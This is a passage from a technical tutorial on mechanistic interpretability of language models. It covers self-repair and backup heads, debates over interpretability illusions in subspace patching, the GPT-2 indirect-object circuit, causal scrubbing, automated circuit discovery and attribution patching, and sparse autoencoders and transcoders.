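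If the original logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the expected loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. Rescaling is also another reason to distrust zero ablation, which can shrink the stream sharply. For one head in the last layer of a small model, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

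### Heads that stop suppressing

Another mechanism involves heads that work against an answer, such as L10H7, the head in the table that lowers the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that on ordinary web text, this head mainly stops the model from repeating itself too readily. After *All's fair in love and*, earlier layers may predict *love* because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier *love* and lowers the score of *love* as the next word, which makes *war* more likely.

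In the indirect-object task, earlier heads copy the right name, so L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, suppress it. When an experimenter removes the name-copying heads, these two have much less to suppress. If one of them contributed −2 to the logit difference before the ablation and −0.5 after it, its contribution rose by 1.5, although it never supported the right name.

McDougall and colleagues measured this rise for every component after the name-copying heads and divided each rise by the total. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. This figure applies to one task in GPT-2 small, and most of the repair came from other components, including heads that began to support the right name. But it shows that a model can recover from an ablation partly because heads that opposed the right name now oppose it less. A researcher who saw only the recovery might look for spare copies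 of the removed heads and miss this change.

### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

A backup that does nothing until another component fails is hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. When it does, no method that scores components one at a time from those measurements can tell the two apart.

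Their method starts from a set of primary heads that the analyst already knows about.

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the primary heads, ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the increase.

Removing the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the combined direct contribution of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Given the three main heads, the method ranked a labelled backup above another candidate 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

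Gong and colleagues tested whether these results depended on which heads they removed first. They repeated the ranking with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at similar depths, and the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also removed the primary heads while holding the method's top eight candidates at their normal outputs, which kept the candidates from responding. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads fixed instead, though the random result varied widely. The candidates were therefore responsible for much of the repair.

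This seems to conflict with the finding that three backup heads barely responded to the loss of the primary ones. Both can be true if a few heads account for most of the response. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, L11H2 and L10H2 contribute about four-fifths of the group's total increase in importance. The label "backup" evidently covers heads that behave differently, and the two teams also used different ablations and measures.

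The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the method's scores agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than a stronger comparison, adding more heads of the same known type. The method can only extend a partial account of a mechanism, because the analyst has to supply the primary set.

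### How patching a direction can open a dormant pathway

Backups cause false negatives. False positives become a concern when researchers patch part of a component, which they often want to do because a model may represent a concept as a direction in activation space, spread across many neurons. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they change only the amount of v in the activation:

patched activation = h + (p′ − p)v

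where h is the current run's activation, and p and p′ measure how far the current run's activation and the other run's activation extend along v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show what can go wrong. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then adds 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so its output is always x. The first value is disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because changing it would affect the output, but it is always zero. The third carries the signal.

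The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it is 5. We patch from the second run into the first along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines the first two values equally. The runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch switched on the dormant value because the runs differed in the disconnected one, while the value that normally carries the signal stayed at 1.

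A transformer's MLP layers have many directions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that represents whether the repeated name comes first or second in an indirect-object sentence. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as desired. They searched in layer 8's MLP neurons, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream leaving that layer.

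The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the patched model gave the wrong name a higher logit on average, which was the aim of the patch.

| What the researchers patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
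| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. "Disconnected" there means only that the part has no direct effect on the three main name-copying heads, since every direction in the stream can affect some later component. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the trained direction activated a pathway the model does not normally use. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which could not have stored anything about names.

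The same mechanism may explain why fact editing works at layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit, which changes one MLP matrix to replace a fact, has almost the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost nearly all its effect. So an edit can succeed in a layer that did not store the original fact.

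### The case against calling it an illusion

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) is by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search. Their strongest argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects a direction that both sides accept as genuine.

In the tiny network, that direction is (0, 0, 1), the third hidden value. It too has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so this part adds −0.8 and 0.8, which cancel. Removing it from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while the full patch moves it to 5. That is only 20% of the full effect, so the proposed test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion. Wu and colleagues argue that this will be common, because a model's activations need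 not avoid directions that have no effect on the next layer. They regard the overlap as an ordinary feature of the network's geometry.

The distinction between dormant and genuine directions also depends on the axes used to describe the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the "illusory" direction play the role of the genuine one. They reply that the same rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

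Wu and colleagues also dispute that the search found anything in the MLP. Patching along the trained direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets about 92% of these prompts right. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction while the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves and the answer stays the same. When they repeated the search, they got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, much as Makelov and colleagues had. In their view, the method gave the MLP a low score because there was nothing to find there. They also object that the experiments on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which risks overfitting.

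Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Their direction also worked on sentences with new names and wording, which is evidence against overfitting in the indirect-object experiment.

The reply shows that a direction isn't necessarily spurious just because it loses most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed. It is a weaker answer to the comparison with the whole layer. If the MLP normally passed on the position of the repeated name, patching all of its neurons should have moved the answer the same way, but it did not. It is still possible, as Makelov and colleagues say, that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel and that the patch separated them. Even then, the patch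 shows what the layer could do after an unusual intervention, not what it does when the model runs normally.

### What patching has to assume

Inferring a component's role in the unmodified model from a patching score requires assumptions that the score does not test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching. The components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant pathways, and the metric must reflect the property of interest. Backup heads violate the first assumption, the MLP result casts doubt on the second, and much of the argument between Makelov and Wu is about the third.

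The list leaves out interactions. Vig and colleagues assumed there were no interactions in their study of gender bias, and on one of their datasets the two directions of patching roughly agreed. The prompts in that dataset differed by a single pronoun, so the bound above suggests that the interaction would be small.

Lin and Liu also checked whether papers state such assumptions. Two people independently coded 30 papers on mechanistic interpretability and found none with a section dedicated to these assumptions. This evidence is limited because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

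A separate audit of ten papers, which also searched the main texts, is more informative. It again found no section dedicated to assumptions, though six of the ten papers discussed theirs in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did all the coding, so the result can't show how common the omission is across the field. The standard was also strict enough that Makelov and colleagues' paper, which is largely about when patching fails, counted only as partial disclosure.

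Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. A researcher who has already run the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt and one patched version can test for interactions with only one more run per component, patching in the opposite direction.

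## Circuits: testing an account of a whole behaviour in small models

Components interact and compensate for one another, so a list of the ones that matter individually doesn't explain a behaviour. Researchers therefore propose a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour, and test it as a unit. The best-known example in a language model is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

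### The task and the proposed algorithm

A typical prompt is *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, and the right answer is *Mary*. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the model, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name also scores above every other word.

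A simple algorithm would solve the task:

1. Find the names that have appeared so far (*Mary*, *John*, *John*).
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out these steps. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, *John*.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
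| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first *John* to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Look back from the second *John* to the first and record its position |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Look back from the second *John* to the word after the first, and record the same position |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from *John* |
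| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to *Mary* and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Support the answer when the name movers are missing |

### How path patching linked the heads

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but the change it makes can reach the output through any later component. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to find out which heads feed into which others. It limits the change to the direct route between a sender and a receiver, using the original prompt and a second version with three unrelated names.

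1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's activation taken from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, let the MLPs recompute, and record what would reach the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt again, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let later components respond, and measure the logit difference.

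Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through a third head. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later generalisation to any number of paths.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, starting with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. The first three heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed name vectors through each head's weights and converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

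They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, since queries determine where a head attends. Four heads had a large effect through these queries. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first *John*, so the researchers called the four S-inhibition heads. They repeated the process with those heads' values as the receiver and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. An induction head usually helps a model continue repeated text. After A B … A, it attends to B and raises B's score. In this circuit, the same attention pattern seems mainly to mark where *John* first appeared.

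The S-inhibition heads might transmit the name *John*, its position, or both, and path patching does not show which. To find out, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Some sentences reversed which of the two name positions held the repeated name, and some used other names. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Name information | Original position | Reversed position |
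|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and name is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, so the information that the heads pass on is largely a position in the sentence.

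### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues removed every head outside it by mean ablation. They took the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, which preserves information about grammar and removes information about which name repeats. Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, F(M) for the full model, and "\ K" for removing a set of heads K. The three criteria use these quantities:

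faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness given K = |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)|

minimality score of head v given K = |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))|

A small faithfulness gap shows that the circuit can do the task without the rest of the heads. The gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. But Wang and colleagues left every MLP in place. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit therefore gives an account of how information moves between words but does not explain the MLP computation that its heads depend on.

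A faithful circuit can still omit half of a mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either works. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, then F(M) = 1 and F(C₁) = 1, so C₁ alone looks perfect. But when C₁ is removed from both the circuit and the model, the empty circuit scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 1. The difference between these scores, 1, is the incompleteness, and it shows that the circuit left out a route.

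GPT-2 small behaves much like this example. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, and its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, it is better than the 26-head circuit. But removing the name movers reduces the full model's logit difference by only about 5%, because backup heads, which the simpler circuit lacks, take over their role.

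Completeness requires the incompleteness score to be small for every subset K of the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. The 26-head circuit had low scores when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but high scores when they built subsets one head at a time to raise the score. The worst score was 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference, and the simpler circuit had similarly large scores under this search. Most of the high-scoring subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

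The minimality test rules out heads that make no difference whatever else is missing. For each head, the researchers had to find at least one set K of other heads such that, with K removed, removing the head as well had a clear effect. L5H5 passed easily. With the other three induction heads already gone, removing it cut the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. L11H9 barely passed. With all the name movers and negative heads gone, removing it cut the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later tested six published circuits. Two of them could lose 20% of their edges (connections from one component's output to another's input) with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

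Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating *Mary* should make it choose *John* more often. They tested this by adding a short sentence, such as *Mary had a good day*, before the part where John gives her something. The model then ranked *John* above *Mary* 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of *John* instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not explain the increase. The researchers concede that someone could have guessed this weakness without the circuit. The model still chose correctly in most cases, and they had not studied how the heads behave on such prompts.

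### Testing what the activations represent

Keeping some heads and deleting others tests which parts belong in the circuit, but not whether, say, an induction head's output represents a position. Causal scrubbing tests claims of that kind. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

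The researcher states a hypothesis about which property of the input each activation represents. If the hypothesis is right, any two inputs that share the property should be interchangeable at that activation. To test this, a program replaces the activation with one from a randomly chosen input that shares the property, does the same for the activations feeding into it, and checks whether the model still performs as well. If performance falls, the activations carried information that the hypothesis left out.

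Wang and colleagues tested what information each group of heads transmits. If the S-inhibition heads transmit only position, replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences that have unrelated names but the same positions should change nothing. The replacement reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, a loss of 31%, so the hypothesis is incomplete. It fits the duplicate-token and induction heads much better. Changing the repeated name for those heads while keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

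Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the full method to a small language model that continues repeated text and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses. Passing the test means little if the hypothesis is vague. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every component allows no replacements, so it passes automatically. A scrubbing score is therefore informative only when reported with how much the hypothesis allowed the researcher to replace.

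Interchange interventions make a sharper prediction. They belong to a theory called causal abstraction, in which a researcher writes down a simple algorithm, maps each of its variables to part of the model, and checks that matching interventions have matching effects. Take a base input b, a source input s, an algorithm A with a variable P, and a model M with an activation h that supposedly represents P. The test asks whether

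M(b, with h set to its value on s) = A(b, with P set to its value on s)

The score is the proportion of input pairs on which the two agree.

In the indirect-object task, P could be the position of the repeated name. In the Mary and John sentence, the second name repeats. Let the source be *When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ball to*, where the first name repeats. If we give the algorithm the source's value of P, it discards the first name in the base sentence, *Mary*, and outputs *John*. Patching the right activation should therefore make the model answer *John*, a name that appears nowhere in the source. This is a more specific test than deleting a head, because it predicts which wrong answer the model will give and not only that it will do worse. The S-inhibition results are in the predicted direction. When only the position was reversed, the average logit difference was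 −0.99, in favour of *John*.

The researcher still has to guess where the model represents the variable. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns, testing the wrong guesses can miss a causal structure that is really there. Distributed alignment search automates part of the guess. It freezes the model's weights and learns a matrix R, whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length 1, and then patches only along those directions:

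patched activation = h(b) + Rᵀ(R h(s) − R h(b))

Training adjusts R so that the patched model gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible, and researchers then test the result on new pairs of inputs. With k = 1, this is the single-direction patch that Makelov and colleagues used to look for the position of the repeated name. The search can also find a dormant pathway, so a high score needs the further checks that Makelov and his critics argued over. The researcher has to supply the algorithm, including the variable P, because the search does not produce it.

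### Automating the search

Finding the indirect-object circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. Each component's input in GPT-2 small is the sum of all earlier outputs, so the model has 32,491 edges, connecting almost every component to every later one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which prunes these edges automatically.

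ACDC starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If D(H) is the divergence between the full model and the current graph H, the rule is

delete the edge if D(H without the edge) − D(H) < τ

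where the researcher chooses the threshold τ. Deleted edges stay deleted, and the algorithm moves on.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as *The war lasted from 1517 to 15*, which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had identified all 68, and they covered all five component types in the manually found circuit.

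Redundancy is also a problem for ACDC. If two edges can each support the answer alone, deleting the first has no effect, so ACDC removes it. The second edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and which edge it contains depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order affected their results. ACDC also missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

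Testing each edge takes a separate run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect from a gradient, the rate at which the output score changes as an activation changes slightly. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If e is an edge's activation and L is the score, then

estimated effect = (e on the corrupted prompt − e on the clean prompt) · (gradient of L at the clean value)

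One backward pass, the procedure used to calculate gradients during training, computes the gradients for every edge. The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the clean value and the corrupted one.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the score equals an input a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers the score by 1. But the score is flat around a = 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. KL divergence always has this problem, because it is at its minimum on the unaltered model, so its gradient there is zero.

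Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce the error by averaging gradients at several blends of the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, five evenly spaced blends set a to 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first blend and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is much closer to −1, and more steps would bring it closer.

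| Method | Model runs for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, on one batch of prompts |
|---|---|
| Patching every edge | About 32,500 forward passes |
| ACDC | Up to about 32,500 forward passes |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| The same with integrated gradients, 5 steps | Roughly five times as many as plain attribution patching |

### What the approximation costs

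Attribution patching takes far less computation than activation patching, but its scores can be poor approximations. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in activation patching scores and tended to be about twice as large. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

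*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the approximation misses important components. Attention can saturate, so that a small change has almost no effect although a full replacement would. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the gradient. The paper addresses the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and the second by dropping random parts of the backward pass. Neither fix removes every error, so the paper also suggests patching random groups of the low-scoring components to estimate how large an effect the method could have missed.

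Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to a patch, which a component's own activation function barely predicts. They therefore add a term for the curvature of the whole downstream network. If δ is the change in activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives,

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For large changes, they split δ into smaller steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

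| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

The correction nearly eliminates the error on the best-studied task but does little for factual recall. On Pythia, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit of 20 heads would leave it out. The correction moves it up to 12th.

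Another option is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors this reveals to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in one GPT-2 test, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. On factual completion, corrections learned from a few exactly measured prompts cut the error in components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%.

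More accurate scores for single edges do not guarantee a better circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that integrated gradients did not consistently reduce the estimation error, but often produced more faithful circuits because it ranked the most important edges better. On the indirect-object task, circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8 on a scale where 1 matches the full model, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. On subject-verb agreement, plain attribution patching found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP too low.

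A circuit that lacks one such edge can fail even if the rest looks right, so overlap with a published circuit is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compare the circuits for two related tasks, naming a capital's country and naming a word's category. The circuits overlap by 0.58, but the category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) shows that discovered circuits also vary with the sample of prompts and the settings.

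### How far the evidence reaches, and who names the heads

The indirect-object study gives good evidence for one causal chain on one family of sentences. Information about where the repeated name first appeared reaches the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name movers attend, and reversing that information makes the model favour the wrong name. The evidence is weaker for the earliest heads, because Wang and colleagues skipped several planned checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time and did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. The circuit also only partly carries over to the larger GPT-2 medium, where a small set of heads again wrote directly to the output, but some of them did not attend to either name.

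The algorithms above can rank heads and prune edges, but people chose the task, the contrasting prompts, the size of component, the cut-off for importance and the names for the results. For example, the eight backup heads are those outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed, a choice Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. One of the eight even attends more to *John* than to *Mary*. The researchers labelled L0H10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it also attends to other words, and it did not show up as a duplicate-token head in their test on random text.

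Labels like these can make an account too easy to adjust. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue for preferring explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that they can't easily be changed to fit contrary data. If every head that fits badly is called a "fuzzy" or "backup" member of an existing class, the list of classes becomes harder to prove wrong.

A head's name can also reflect the task more than the head. L10H7 is called a "negative name mover" in sentences about *Mary* and *John*, but it also suppresses repetition in ordinary web text. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except suppress repetition, 76.9% of its effect on web text remained. That result is stronger support for a name than any score on a single task. Papers can even give the same head different names. Zhang and Wang describe L4H11 as a duplicate-token head, although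 Wang and colleagues class it as a previous-token head.

In 2024, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* said the main drawback of automated discovery was that it did not provide interpretations of individual components. Researchers have since asked AI agents to provide these interpretations, but a famous circuit is a poor test because an agent can recall its labels from the published literature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the "canonical" heads of the indirect-object circuit and credits the work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. GPT-5 also says that the S-inhibition heads directly lower the repeated name's score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, these heads act mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention. A path-patching run would reveal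 this difference even if the listed head numbers were correct.

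## Learned features, neurons and attribution graphs in larger models

The circuits described so far consist mainly of attention heads in small models. The indirect-object study left every MLP in place and did not explain what any of them computed. To study MLPs in larger models, researchers need units that are much smaller than a layer and have roles a person can describe. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, like the neuron in *Zoom In* that responds to cats and cars, so much of the field turned to features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space, learned by a second network, that researchers take to represent one concept. In 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons.

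### Why researchers stopped studying single neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two discouraging results from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Researchers at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure.

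The usual explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features also have to be sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

A layer with two neurons shows how this can work. Its three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure how far the activations extend along each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strength.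 The first neuron responds to all three features, so it looks polysemantic. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons has only two features, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron, which no rotation could do for three features in the same layer.

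### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If h is the vector of activations, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists how active each feature is, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a constant plus the sum of the active directions. In its basic form, training minimises

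loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so the network learns to use few features at a time. The researcher chooses λ and the size of the dictionary. The loss has no term for what a feature means or for what the model does with the activations. People or other language models label the features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which each one is most active.

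An SAE describes a state of the model, but not the computation that produces the next state. A transcoder has the same form and imitates that computation: it reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Similar features often turn up at many layers, though, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, note that the duplicates make diagrams of the model's computation hard to read. A cross-layer transcoder reduces the duplication by letting each feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later one. Its prediction for the MLP output at layer k is

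m̂ₖ = Σ W_dec(ℓ→k) z_ℓ + bₖ, summed over all layers ℓ up to and including k

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Their sparsity penalty was λ Σ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × zᵢ), where c is a constant, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of feature i's concatenated decoder vectors, and zᵢ is the feature's activation. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty works more like a count of active features.

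| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Average reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Even with three times as many features, the reconstruction of the commercial model was nearly twice as inaccurate.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps, for one prompt, how features influence one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in seven steps.

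1. Train a cross-layer transcoder and substitute its features for the model's MLPs.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the numbers by which it divides the stream when rescaling it, and hold all of these fixed.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
4. Calculate the influence of each active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output.
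5. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and label them by hand.
7. Change some of these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Step 2 makes step 4 simple. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold, so the input to any feature is a plain sum. The contribution of source feature s to target feature t is

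A(s→t) = activation of s × connection weight from s to t

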